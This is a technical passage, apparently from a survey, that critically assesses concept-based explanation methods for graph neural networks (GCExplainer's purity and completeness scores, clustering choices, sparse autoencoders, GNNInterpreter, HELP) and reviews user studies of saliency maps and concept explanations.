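Purity measures how alike the drawings of one concept are. It uses the graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn one graph into another, where a change adds or removes a node or an edge. For example, a house is at distance 1 from the same house with an extra edge between two of its nodes, and at distance 2 from the same house with an extra node attached, because the new node also adds an edge. GCExplainer's purity score is the average distance between the three drawings closest to the cluster's centre. Despite the name, a lower score is better, and 0 means the three drawings are identical.

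Computing this distance takes a long time for large graphs, so Magister and colleagues scored only drawings with at most 15 nodes and left concepts with larger drawings out of the average. This makes averages hard to compare, because a setting that produces many large, messy drawings can still get a good average from the few small ones. On BA-Grid, some combinations of layer and clustering algorithm produced no score. The number of concepts also varies between clustering algorithms, so their averages do not cover comparable sets.

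The 2022 paper by Magister and colleagues computes purity differently. It reports only the best concept's score for each dataset and caps the drawings at 10 to 13 nodes. A dataset can therefore score near zero even if many of its concepts are impure.

### Results on seven datasets

The scores below are from GCExplainer's original evaluation, which used 10 clusters for four datasets and 30 for the other three.

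| Dataset | $k$ | Completeness | GNN accuracy | Best purity | Worst purity | Average purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-Shapes | 10 | 0.964 | 0.956 | 0 | 10.0 | 3.375 |
| BA-Community | 30 | 0.678 | 0.990 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 4.923 |
| BA-Grid | 10 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tree-Cycles | 10 | 0.949 | 0.955 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.167 |
| Tree-Grid | 10 | 0.965 | 0.957 | 0 | 8.5 | 3.100 |
| Mutagenicity | 30 | 0.713 | 0.869 | 0 | 14.5 | 6.968 |
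| REDDIT-BINARY | 30 | 0.967 | 0.899 | 0 | 14.0 | 5.400 |

These seven completeness scores average 0.891, but the GCExplainer abstract gives 0.753, both in the preprint and on the workshop page. The individual scores are probably more reliable, because those for BA-Shapes, BA-Grid and Tree-Cycles reappear in the paper's separate tests of its design. The accuracies of 0.990 for BA-Community and 0.952 for BA-Grid are reversed in the paper's appendix, so the two values must be swapped in one of the tables.

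Completeness was high on four of the five synthetic datasets and on REDDIT-BINARY, but not on BA-Community or Mutagenicity. Magister and colleagues attribute the BA-Community result to the two base graphs, whose 600 nodes make up only two of the eight classes but account for many of the concepts. This fits how k-means works, because minimising the total distance to the centres places many of them in a large and varied group of nodes, leaving the rest for the six house classes. One cluster mixed the tops and bottoms of houses. Magister and colleagues also consider that GCExplainer may do badly when nodes have features, as they do in BA-Community, or that the GNN itself may fail to separate the classes.

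The paper reports that the concepts describe 71.3% of the Mutagenicity dataset. That is generous, because the dataset has only two classes, and always guessing the more common one would be right at least half the time. On BA-Community, the same strategy would be right only about 21% of the time. Rings appeared in several Mutagenicity clusters, some of which contained molecules from both classes, while NO₂ appeared in only one of the drawings shown in the paper.

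The purity scores also need to be read with caution. Magister and colleagues call the averages for the synthetic datasets reasonably close to 0, but a house has only five nodes and six edges, so an average distance of 3.375 on BA-Shapes is large. They attribute the worst scores to the densely connected base graph. BA-Grid's perfect average probably excludes clusters from that part of the graph, because their drawings are too large to score.

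*Encoding Concepts in Graph Neural Networks* reran GCExplainer on the same datasets with five random seeds each. It also introduced a method with a built-in concept layer, and reported completeness up to about 12% higher than GCExplainer's on BA-Shapes, BA-Community, Tree-Grid and Mutagenicity. Magister and colleagues trained that layer together with the GNN, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from k-means missing concepts and how much from the new network having clearer ones.

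### Choosing k, n and the layer

The user has to choose both $k$ and $n$, and Magister and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the user may know things about the data that no score reflects. They tested several settings on BA-Shapes:

| $k$ | Completeness | Purity, $n = 1$ | Purity, $n = 2$ | Purity, $n = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.810 | 8.375 | 1.000 | 6.000 |
| 10 | 0.964 | 3.500 | 3.375 | 5.500 |
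| 15 | 0.956 | 3.455 | 2.417 | 0.000 |

Completeness doesn't depend on $n$, which only affects the drawings. It rises sharply from 5 clusters to 10 and then levels off. The drop of 0.008 at 15 clusters amounts to about one test node. The leveling off supports the choice of $k = 10$, since more clusters mostly split existing concepts into near-copies.

The purity scores, where 0 is perfect, don't support the setting Magister and colleagues prefer, $k = 10$ and $n = 2$. It scores 3.375, while $k = 5$ and $n = 2$ scores 1.000 despite missing several concepts, and $k = 15$ and $n = 3$ scores 0. The score of 0 may be based on very few concepts, because drawings that reach three steps out often exceed the size limit. On REDDIT-BINARY, purity was best at $n = 1$, but small drawings tend to look alike because there is less in them. After looking at the drawings, Magister and colleagues preferred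 $n = 2$ because those at $n = 1$ showed too little of the graph to be useful.

The choice of layer leads to a similar conflict. On BA-Shapes, completeness was 0.612 at the first message-passing layer, 0.752 at the second and 0.964 at the third. This is to be expected, since training pushes the last layers to separate the classes. Purity was perfect at two of the earlier layers but worsened to 3.500 and 5.375 at the last two. (The purity table lists one more layer than the completeness table, so the rows can't be matched exactly.) Magister and colleagues gave more weight to completeness because of purity's limitations.

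### What completeness misses

Magister and colleagues compared k-means with two other clustering methods. Agglomerative hierarchical clustering starts with each node in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. DBSCAN finds regions where many representations lie close together and treats each one as a cluster.

They listed eight concepts they expected to find in BA-Shapes. Two are the top of a house, with and without the edge that attaches the house to the base graph. Two are the middle and the bottom of a house regardless of that edge, and the other four are the middle and the bottom on the near or far side of it. They then looked through the clusters and counted how many of the eight appeared. K-means found up to five in the GNN's original representations, and up to six when they compressed the representations first. Hierarchical clustering and DBSCAN found none,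 at any layer and with any form of compression. In the examples they drew, a cluster contained nodes from one particular house, so it couldn't serve as a concept that applies to all houses.

Completeness scores differed little between the three algorithms. The best score on BA-Shapes was 0.964 for both k-means and DBSCAN, and 0.956 for hierarchical clustering. On Tree-Cycles, hierarchical clustering reached 0.983, higher than any variant of k-means, but Magister and colleagues still rejected it there because its drawings made less sense to them.

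Most clusters behind the high completeness scores on BA-Shapes must somehow separate the positions in a house. If each house formed a single cluster, the decision tree could label at most two of its five nodes correctly, and completeness could not exceed about 0.66 even if the tree labelled every node in the base graph correctly. A cluster with only the two middle nodes of one house would fit both BA-Shapes results, which at first seem incompatible, because its nodes share a label but it gives no information about other houses.

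Completeness measures only whether the clusters contain enough information to recover the labels, so it can be high even when the clusters are useless as explanations. Four clusters that exactly matched the four labels of BA-Shapes would score 1.000, but a reader would learn nothing from them about houses or the edges that attach them. A high score also doesn't show that the GNN relies on the clusters. The best evidence for k-means in this comparison is the count of expected concepts, but people knew which concepts to expect only because they had added the houses to the graph themselves.

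### Beyond one concept per node

K-means assigns every node to exactly one cluster, which Magister and colleagues name as the main limitation of both GCExplainer and their later method. An atom that belongs to a ring and is also next to a nitro group has to go in the ring cluster, the nitro cluster, or a separate cluster for the combination.

Their later method does not require users to fix the number of clusters. It rescales the numbers in a node's representation to lie between 0 and 1, rounds each one to 0 or 1, and treats all nodes with the same resulting code as one concept. A representation with $m$ numbers allows up to $2^m$ codes, and training determines how many of them the GNN uses. Very small clusters can therefore form. On BA-Shapes, one cluster contained a single node, the top of a house that a random edge had joined to the base graph. GCExplainer did not reveal such rare cases.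 However, users of the later method may have to look through many concepts.

Other methods allow several concepts per input. They look quite different from k-means, but all of them approximate a representation as a weighted sum of concept directions:

$$h_i \approx \sum_{j=1}^{k} u_{ij}\, v_j.$$

Here $v_j$ is the direction of concept $j$, a vector of the same dimension as the representation, and $u_{ij}$ is the weight of that concept in input $i$. The concepts found depend on what further constraints are imposed. Without any, there is no unique solution, because one can mix the directions in endless ways and adjust the weights to compensate.

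| Method | Weights $u_{ij}$ | Directions $v_j$ | Effect on the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | One weight is 1, the others are 0 | The cluster centres | Each input has exactly one concept, with no degrees |
| Single neurons | The neurons' own values | One axis per neuron | No fitting is needed, but a concept spread over several neurons is easy to miss |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | Zero or positive | Zero or positive | Concepts add up and never cancel out |
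| Sparse autoencoder | Zero or positive, mostly zero | Free, often more of them than neurons | Each input uses a few concepts from a large stock |

A neuron is one position in the representation, so it has a value for every node. In *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) tested whether single neurons in a GNN respond to patterns that people can describe. They combined simple descriptions, such as "is a carbon atom" or "is next to an oxygen atom", using "and", "or" and "not". For each neuron, they searched for the description that best matched the nodes where the neuron was active.

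A description matches a neuron well if the nodes it covers overlap with the nodes where the neuron is active. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 nodes, a description covers 12, and 8 nodes are in both sets. Together the sets contain 14 nodes, so the overlap is 8/14, or 0.57. Xuanyuan and colleagues multiply this by the share of the neuron's total activity that falls on the shared nodes. If that share is 90%, the score is 0.51.

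Xuanyuan and colleagues studied GNNs with three message-passing layers. In one trained on MUTAG, an older molecule dataset than Mutagenicity, they found neurons that detected carbon rings and at least three that detected NO₂ groups with slight variations. A GNN that predicted the genre of films from networks of actors had neurons that responded to the number of neighbours. One was active for actors with at most seven neighbours and pushed the prediction towards "action", while another was active for at most five and pushed it towards "romance". Some neurons matched a description well but contributed little to any prediction. They also found that neurons became harder to interpret with longer training, even after the GNN's performance had stopped improving.

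With a logical description, readers don't have to guess what the examples have in common, as they do with a set of drawings. But people have to supply the basic vocabulary, which makes the method less unsupervised than k-means, and the search can miss patterns that the vocabulary can't express.

Non-negative matrix factorisation finds weights and directions that are all zero or positive. Concepts therefore cannot cancel each other out, so each acts as a component that is present to some degree. The method requires representations without negative numbers, which many networks produce because their layers replace negative values with zero.

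In the six-node toy case, positive weights on the directions (2, 1) and (0, 1) reproduce all six representations exactly. Node 1 is 0.5 of each direction and node 5 is 3.5 of each, so the factorisation represents them as the same mixture at different strengths, whereas K-means put them in different clusters because they are far apart. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit just as well, so even these constraints don't always determine the concepts.

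Sparse autoencoders, now common for language models, go further by allowing more concepts than the representation has neurons. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild its own input. It first computes the concept weights, $u_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_i + b)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros and $W$ and $b$ are learned. It then rebuilds the representation from those weights and the learned directions. A common training loss is

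$$\Big\lVert h_i - \sum_j u_{ij} v_j \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j u_{ij}.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt representation, and the second penalises large weights, which drives most of them to zero. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by shrinking all the weights and stretching the directions. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer active concepts per input but makes the rebuilt representation less accurate.

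In the toy case, adding (1, 1) as a third direction would allow sparser weights. Nodes 1 and 5 lie along it, so each needs one concept instead of two. Node 4 still needs two, since (6, 4) is twice (1, 1) plus twice (2, 1). Across all six nodes, the number of non-zero weights falls from 10 to 8, but there is one more concept to interpret. A real autoencoder would only approximate such weights, because it computes them in a single step.

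The user again chooses the number of directions, like $k$ in k-means. With too few, unrelated patterns may share a direction, and with too many, one pattern may split into several narrow ones, as the sea did in ACE.

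## Which kind of explanation do people understand better?

Magister and colleagues conclude that concept-based explanations are more intuitive than GNNExplainer's, but they ran no user study. Their evidence is their own reading of three drawings for node 514 of BA-Shapes. Most of the relevant experiments with people used image classifiers instead of GNNs.

What an experiment measures also matters, because people can like an explanation, or recognise a pattern in it, without being able to predict what the model will do next. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) measures these separately. Forty-two people picked out examples that didn't belong to a concept and rated how clear the concepts were. Another test, with 24 people, measured "forward simulatability", the ability to predict a model's output from its explanation.

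### The comparison on node 514

Two of the three drawings are GCExplainer's displays for this node. Magister and colleagues conclude from them that the house and the edge attaching it to the base graph both matter for predicting the house's top node. The third drawing is GNNExplainer's subgraph, with arrows showing the direction of influence between nodes. Magister and colleagues acknowledge that the arrows add information, but they find the drawing less intuitive for readers who don't know how a GNN works.

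This is an opinion about a single node, from people who already knew what to look for because they knew that houses determined the labels. When two drawings of another concept contained an extra edge, they disregarded it because they knew it was one of the random edges in the dataset. They also left noisy concepts from the base graph out of the figure. Someone examining an unfamiliar GNN would have to separate pattern from noise without this knowledge.

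They still give a plausible reason for the claim, which is that important structure is easier to understand when people see it in several examples. With one drawing, a reader can't tell whether an edge belongs to the pattern or just happens to be there. If five drawings all contain a house but the edges around it differ, the reader can ignore those edges. GNNExplainer's usual output doesn't allow this comparison because it is a single subgraph.

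However, GCExplainer's drawings need the comparison more. They show the whole neighbourhood without marking which parts mattered, whereas GNNExplainer removes most of it. On BA-Shapes, Magister and colleagues found concepts harder to identify at $n = 3$ than at $n = 2$, because nodes from the base graph cluttered the drawings. They also say in their conclusion that subgraphs can be difficult to reason about.

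People comparing examples of a concept can rule out a feature only if some of the examples lack it. Carbon rings are so common in molecules that every example shown for a cluster might contain one, even if the GNN was responding to something attached to the ring. Concept extraction should therefore be most intuitive on datasets like BA-Shapes, where the same motif appears in many different surroundings.

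### Predicting a classifier from saliency maps

Saliency maps for images are a reasonable stand-in for GNNExplainer's output, since they also mark the parts of one input that mattered. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such maps help people predict a network's output. The 64 participants, who had technical backgrounds, each looked at 14 new photographs and predicted whether the network would detect a cat or, in half of the cases, a horse.

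For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar training images and the network's results on them. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants also saw a saliency map for each of the 12 images. Nobody saw a map for the new photograph, because it would have explained the prediction they had to guess.

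Participants with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is barely statistically significant ($p = 0.045$) and amounts to less than one extra photograph out of 14. Always answering "yes, the network will detect it" would have scored 71%, because the network detected the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants had no way of knowing that, but their lower scores show how little they had learned about the network's behaviour.

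Participants also overestimated the network's accuracy. Their answers implied a success rate of 67.3%, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of its correct detections, 46.9% of its false alarms and 36.7% of its misses. The maps made no difference to their confidence.

The maps did change what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants to list the features they thought the network was sensitive to. With maps, 83.9% of the listed features were things a map could highlight, such as legs, ears or a saddle, compared with 54.6% without maps. But a network can also depend on properties such as contrast or lighting, which a map can't locate in particular pixels, and people who concentrate on the highlighted parts might overlook them.

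In this experiment, people have to combine a dozen local explanations into a general idea of the network, which is hard. The experiment doesn't test whether a map helps someone understand the one prediction it explains. But anyone using GNNExplainer's subgraphs to predict how a GNN will behave on new nodes would face the same difficulty.

### The caption test, and a condition nobody reported

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) asked people a simpler question about saliency maps in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV. They trained networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with captions written on them. In one training set the caption always named the right object, and in others random words replaced some or all of the captions. A network could therefore learn to use the caption, the rest of the picture, or both. To find out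 which, they removed the captions and measured accuracy again. Accuracy would stay high only if the network relied on the picture.

Fifty crowd workers then saw saliency maps for one of two networks, trained with either correct or random captions. Each worker did six tasks, covering the three classes and two ways of making the maps. In each task, the worker looked at four images with their maps and rated on a 10-point scale how important the picture and the caption each were to the network.

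The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Workers were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For cabs, both networks relied more on the picture, yet workers thought the caption mattered more to the network trained with correct captions. The result also depended on the type of map, since whenever one type conveyed the right answer, the other failed to.

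The workers in Kim and colleagues' experiment rated only saliency maps. The original paper also compared TCAV scores with the networks' accuracy on images without captions and found a close match, but it reported no test of people using the scores. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a later review by Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), nevertheless says that users of TCAV scores were almost always right in this experiment. Kim is an author of both papers, so the claim might rest on unpublished results, though the review attributes it to the original experiment. The review also misreports "52% of the time" as 52% of users, and it says that one network relied on the caption and the other on the picture, when both relied on the picture for cabs.

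People would probably do well with TCAV scores on this task, because a higher score for "picture" than for "caption" makes the answer nearly obvious. But someone first has to suspect that captions matter and supply examples of them. With unsupervised concepts, people instead have to work out what a group of examples has in common.

The original paper describes one doctor's response to TCAV scores for a network that graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. The network often rated mild cases as moderate, and the scores indicated that it associated the mild grade with a type of aneurysm more typical of the moderate one. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a global explanation can help an expert identify a recurring error.

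### Do people recognise extracted concepts?

People scored almost perfectly on ACE's intruder test, which is good evidence that they can see what its clusters have in common. Ghorbani and colleagues also asked the same people to choose between patches from one concept and a random set of patches, and to describe their choice in one word. *ConEx* (2026) reports a user study that measures whether different people describe an image concept in similar words.

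Naming a concept is a harder test than spotting an intruder. Two people can both notice that a picture of grass doesn't belong among pictures of wheels, yet disagree about whether the concept is "wheel" or "car". Neither test shows that people can predict what the network will do. The results also may not apply to graphs, because ACE's patches isolate a small part of a photograph, while GCExplainer draws a node's whole neighbourhood.

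In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used existing human labels instead of a user study. They trained sparse autoencoders on the representations of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, and checked whether the resulting concepts matched the labels. One dataset had labels for bird features, such as belly pattern, and the other for objects in everyday scenes.

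A concept matches a label well if it is active on the pictures with that label and inactive on the rest. Klotz and colleagues measure this with the $F_1$ score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

$TP$ is the number of labelled pictures on which the concept is active, $FP$ the number of other pictures on which it is active, and $FN$ the number of labelled pictures on which it is inactive. Suppose 100 pictures are labelled as showing a striped belly, and a concept is active on 60 of them and on 20 other pictures. Then $TP = 60$, $FP = 20$ and $FN = 40$, so the score is $120/180$, or 0.67.

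The matches improved when Klotz and colleagues let up to three concepts together represent one label. An autoencoder may have one concept for stripes and another for bellies, but none for striped bellies. But on the bird pictures, every type of autoencoder still scored well below simple classifiers trained on the labels. The representations therefore contained information about human concepts that the unsupervised autoencoders did not isolate.

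A match can also be a coincidence. If most birds with striped bellies also have long beaks, a concept for long beaks would seem to match "striped belly". Klotz and colleagues tested for this with pairs of pictures that differ in a single feature, which they made with an image-editing model. If an edit replaces a solid belly with a striped one, the concepts matched to "striped" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. Their score is

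$$\Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the concepts matched to the added feature, counting 1 for switching on, −1 for switching off and 0 for no change. $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the removed feature. A perfect set of concepts would score 2 on the bird pictures.

Larger autoencoders did not always do better on this test. Klotz and colleagues compared sizes from 128 to 4,096 concepts. With one type of autoencoder, the matches to bird labels kept improving up to 2,048 concepts, but the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. For this reason, the researchers recommend moderate sizes.

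The coincidence problem applies to GCExplainer too, since carbon rings might appear in every drawing of a cluster even if the GNN doesn't respond to them. Changing one part of the graph at a time would help show what the GNN responds to.

### How many concepts can people use?

Even if every concept is clear, there may be too many to reason with. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, using 125 online participants and a network that classifies scenes. Their explanations are weighted sums of concepts that people have defined and named in advance. In one example, a bed in the photograph adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom", and a sofa subtracts 1.3.

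Participants ticked the concepts they saw in a photograph, and the interface used their ticks to calculate scores for four possible classes. They then chose the class they thought the network had predicted. Three groups worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. A fourth saw, instead of concepts, ten example images that the network assigned to a class.

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photograph | Accuracy in predicting the network |
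|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Ten example images | – | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

With more concepts, people took longer and missed a larger share of the concepts present in the photograph. All four groups were far more accurate than the 25% expected from guessing, but the differences between them are too small to mean much. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 22 to 30 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, the 4.8-point advantage of 8 concepts over example images has a standard error of about 7 points.

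Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the accuracy figures for the concept groups from the concepts each participant ticked, not from the participants' own final choices. They counted the class with the highest score according to those ticks as the participant's answer. They had also selected photographs for which correct ticks lead to the right class, so anyone who ticked perfectly would have scored 100%. The figures therefore measure how well people recognise the concepts, and are only weak evidence of whether they understood the network.

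In a separate question, participants chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, knowing that longer explanations accounted for more of the network's predictions. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Sixteen was the most popular choice (33%), even though people who worked with 16 concepts were no better at predicting the network than people who worked with 8, and recognised a smaller share of the concepts.

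GCExplainer's 10 or 30 clusters would fall within the limit of 32 that Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest. However, the clusters have no names, and working out what 30 sets of drawings mean is probably harder than ticking 30 words on a list. Like the example images, GCExplainer shows people inputs that the network treats alike, and they have to find the pattern themselves. The group with example images did about as well as the others in less time, which is mildly encouraging for GCExplainer.

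### Text and drawings for GNNs

The clearest user study on GNNs compares ways of presenting an explanation. Armgaan, Jain and colleagues (2025) developed *GNNXEMPLAR*, a global method that describes in words how a GNN recognises each class. They showed 60 people five pairs, each containing the same explanation as text and as a drawing of a subgraph, and participants chose the version they preferred.

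The 60 participants chose the text in 200 of 300 cases, and 45 of them chose it more often than the drawing. On the two questions about BA-Shapes, they preferred the text by 42 to 18 and by 38 to 22. The vote was closest, at 36 to 24, on a question for which Armgaan and colleagues had deliberately picked a small, simple drawing to check that people weren't choosing text out of habit. The narrower margin fits their view that drawings become a problem when crowded, though one question isn't enough to establish that.

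Both versions were global, so the survey gives no reason to prefer either global or local explanations. It suggests that people might find GNNExplainer and GCExplainer easier to use if their output came with a description in words, since both return drawings. But the survey measured only which explanations participants preferred, not whether they could predict what the GNN would do, and a fluent sentence can appeal even to someone who has misunderstood the model.

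No published study appears to have given people a local explanation and a concept-based explanation of the same GNN and tested which they understood better. Comparing scores across the image studies can't settle the question. Scores were 60.7% with saliency maps in one experiment and 64.8% with eight concepts in another, but random guessing would have scored 50% in the first and 25% in the second. The experiments also used different networks and photographs, and only the first score is based on people's own predictions.

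## How much of a model's behaviour does each kind cover?

GCExplainer seems to have a clear advantage in coverage, because it assigns every node to a concept, while GNNExplainer explains one prediction at a time. But coverage can mean at least four things:

- Inputs: how many of the GNN's predictions come with an explanation.
- Classes: whether the explanations include every class, and every pattern that leads the GNN to predict it.
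- Combinations: whether they show how several patterns together produce a label.
- Stages: whether they show what happens at each step between the input and the label.

### Inputs

GNNExplainer can explain any prediction, but it has to learn a new mask for each one. At the 100 to 300 training epochs that Ying and colleagues used, explaining all 700 nodes of BA-Shapes would take between 70,000 and 210,000 epochs, and someone would have to look at 700 subgraphs. GCExplainer gives every node a concept after a single run of the GNN and one round of clustering. PGExplainer also avoids the repeated optimisation, but it still produces one subgraph per prediction.

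However, a node can be assigned a concept that doesn't explain its label. GCExplainer nominally covers all 1,400 nodes in BA-Community by assigning each to one of 30 clusters, but its completeness there was only 0.678, so the concept suggests the wrong label for about a third of the nodes.

Magister and colleagues blame the 600 base-graph nodes that dominate the clusters, although the 160 houses contain 800 nodes. They also suggest that the GNN fails to separate the classes, but this is hard to reconcile with the performance of its final linear layer, which uses these representations to label at least 95% of the test nodes correctly. A linear layer can separate classes by small differences in particular directions, whereas k-means groups nodes only by overall distance. So the clustering probably loses information that the representations contain.

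A single example can easily hide this problem. For node 396 of BA-Community, which is in the middle of a house, GCExplainer displayed a house attached to the base graph, while GNNExplainer highlighted only the base graph. Magister and colleagues consider GCExplainer's concept the better explanation. Even if they are right about this node, the clusters still fail for a third of the nodes.

### Rare patterns and unusual inputs

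GCExplainer's default display shows only a cluster's most typical nodes, so it can hide rare patterns. Suppose a cluster contains 200 ring atoms, and six of them are next to a nitro group that changes the prediction. The drawings would probably all show plain rings. GNNExplainer works on individual molecules, so it should mark the nitro group if the prediction depends on it.

GCExplainer's alternative display helps a little because it starts with the node in question, so the nitro group would be visible, although nothing would mark it as important. Increasing $k$ might give the six atoms their own cluster, but a separate centre for six nodes out of thousands would probably do little to reduce the k-means objective.

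Local explainers can also miss rare patterns, because they reveal one only if someone explains an input that contains it. Mutagenicity has 4,337 molecules, so explaining a few at random would probably miss six unusual ones.

### Classes, and what one prototype leaves out

GCExplainer clusters nodes from all classes together, so it can't guarantee a clear concept for each class. Magister and colleagues suggest counting how many of a class's nodes fall in each concept. Comparing these counts for predicted and true labels could reveal weaknesses in the GNN.

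Global methods such as XGNN instead take the classes one at a time and generate a graph for each. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, do this without XGNN's second network or its hand-written rules. Their method, also called GNNInterpreter, gives every possible edge a probability and adjusts the probabilities step by step to maximise

$$\phi_c(G) + \mu \cos\big(\psi(G), \bar{\psi}_c\big).$$

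The first term, $\phi_c(G)$, is the GNN's score for class $c$ before it converts scores to probabilities. The second term, weighted by $\mu$, compares $\psi(G)$, the GNN's representation of the generated graph, with $\bar{\psi}_c$, the average representation of the class's training graphs. Additional penalties keep the graph small and connected.

When Wang and Shen removed the comparison with real graphs for mutagenic molecules, the GNN scored the generated graphs much higher, but they no longer contained any NO₂. The graph that a GNN scores highest may therefore look nothing like real graphs.

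On the older MUTAG dataset, GNNInterpreter took 12 seconds per class and XGNN took 128. The GNN gave GNNInterpreter's graphs an average probability of 1.000 for both classes, compared with 0.986 and 0.991 for XGNN's. These probabilities mostly show that the optimisation worked, since both methods are designed to produce high ones. They don't measure how much of a class the generated graphs represent.

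A single generated graph can leave out other inputs that the model puts in the same class, as Wang and Shen found. They trained a GNN to recognise several motifs with coloured nodes, including "House-X", a house whose square has both diagonals. Its test accuracy was 99.6%. The graph generated for House-X did not match the motif, although the GNN classified it as House-X with complete confidence. Wang and Shen guessed from the differences that the GNN relied only on the number and colours of each node's neighbours. They then found eight other motifs that fit this rule and attached each one to the same 5,000 base graphs. The GNN mislabelled between 55% and 88% of these graphs as House-X, depending on the motif. It classified the real House-X correctly in 99.8% of cases.

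This is a success for a global method, because explaining test predictions one by one would probably have missed the flaw. The high test accuracy suggests that the test graphs rarely contained such motifs. But the generated graph shows only one of at least nine motifs that lead the GNN to predict House-X, and Wang and Shen had to work out the other eight themselves. A prototype also doesn't show how often a pattern occurs in real data or which inputs it accounts for.

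GNNInterpreter can sample several graphs per class, but this doesn't solve the problem because it samples each edge independently. If each graph in a class contains either a ring or a house, giving the edges of both shapes a probability of 0.5 would mostly produce fragments of each.

Some classes may have no characteristic pattern. The graph generated for non-mutagenic molecules contained nothing distinctive, yet the GNN assigned it to that class with a probability of 1. Wang and Shen took this as a sign of "bias attribution", where a GNN predicts one class by default unless it finds evidence for another, and further experiments supported this. A local method such as GNNExplainer is at a disadvantage here because it can only select from the edges a molecule has, and the reason for the prediction may be the absence of NO₂.

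### How concepts combine into a label

A list of concepts may not be enough to predict a graph's label. In Grid-House, a synthetic dataset, a graph belongs to the positive class if it contains a grid or a house, but not both. A node in a house could therefore come from either class, depending on whether the graph also contains a grid.

GCExplainer's completeness score doesn't account for such combinations. Jürß, Magister and colleagues (2023) point out in *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* that the score is the accuracy of predicting a graph's label from one node's concept at a time, averaged over all the nodes. They instead predict the label from the graph's multiset of concepts, which records how often each concept occurs. For Grid-House, a multiset with house nodes and no grid nodes would indicate the positive class.

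A multiset still doesn't record the arrangement. Two molecules can each contain one ring and one nitro group, attached to each other in one molecule and far apart in the other. HELP, the method that Jürß and colleagues propose, addresses this by building larger concepts out of smaller ones:

1. It runs a few message-passing layers and clusters the node representations with k-means, across a batch of graphs.
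2. Within each graph, it merges connected nodes from the same cluster into a single new node, whose representation is the average of theirs. Two nitro groups in different parts of a molecule stay separate.
3. It links the new nodes wherever the original nodes shared an edge, and repeats the process on this smaller graph.
4. After the last merge, it runs further message-passing layers, adds up the node representations and predicts the label.

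If the first round turns a ring and a nitro group into one node each, the next round can represent "a ring next to a nitro group". On a synthetic dataset in which small motifs form larger ones, Jürß and colleagues found concepts such as "at least two neighbouring houses" in later rounds.

HELP makes its predictions from the representations. To test the concepts, Jürß and colleagues train a separate decision tree that predicts the label from the multiset after each merge. They also introduce conformity, the share of a concept's merged subgraphs whose exact shape makes up at least 10% of the concept. If a concept contains 60 nitro groups, 32 rings and eight subgraphs that are all different, its conformity is 92%.

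The table compares HELP's concepts after the first merge with GCExplainer's. All values are percentages. The BBBP dataset records whether molecules can pass from the blood into the brain. In the rows for atom features, the tree uses only the nodes' original features, not the graph's structure.

| Dataset | Concepts | Accuracy of the GNN | Completeness | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | HELP | 77.0 | 73.7 | 83.6 |
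| Mutagenicity | GCExplainer | 80.5 | 77.5 | 16.5 |
| Mutagenicity | Atom features | – | 62.1 | – |
| BBBP | HELP | 85.0 | 80.8 | 84.8 |
| BBBP | GCExplainer | 84.9 | 86.0 | 5.8 |
| BBBP | Atom features | – | 79.4 | – |

GCExplainer's concepts predict the labels slightly better than HELP's, but they are far less uniform. Part of the difference in uniformity is probably because GCExplainer doesn't identify which part of a node's neighbourhood belongs to the concept, whereas HELP records exactly which nodes it merged. Completeness is easy to overrate, since HELP's concepts score only 1.4 points higher on BBBP than a simple count of atoms.

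Conformity handles rare patterns poorly. If nitro groups make up 8% of a concept's subgraphs, it counts them as noise, even if they determine the label of the molecules that contain them.

### What pooling hides

GNNExplainer treats the GNN as a single function from input to output, so it doesn't show the stages in between. GCExplainer shows one stage, usually the last message-passing layer. A user can cluster each layer separately, but that doesn't show how one layer's concepts turn into the next layer's.

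Graph classification adds a pooling step that combines all the node representations into one. Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues (2026) report in *Subgraph Concept Networks* that earlier work found no meaningful clusters after this step. They attribute this to mean pooling, which obscures the important nodes by averaging them with all the others. In a molecule with 53 atoms, the three atoms of a nitro group would contribute less than 6% of the average.

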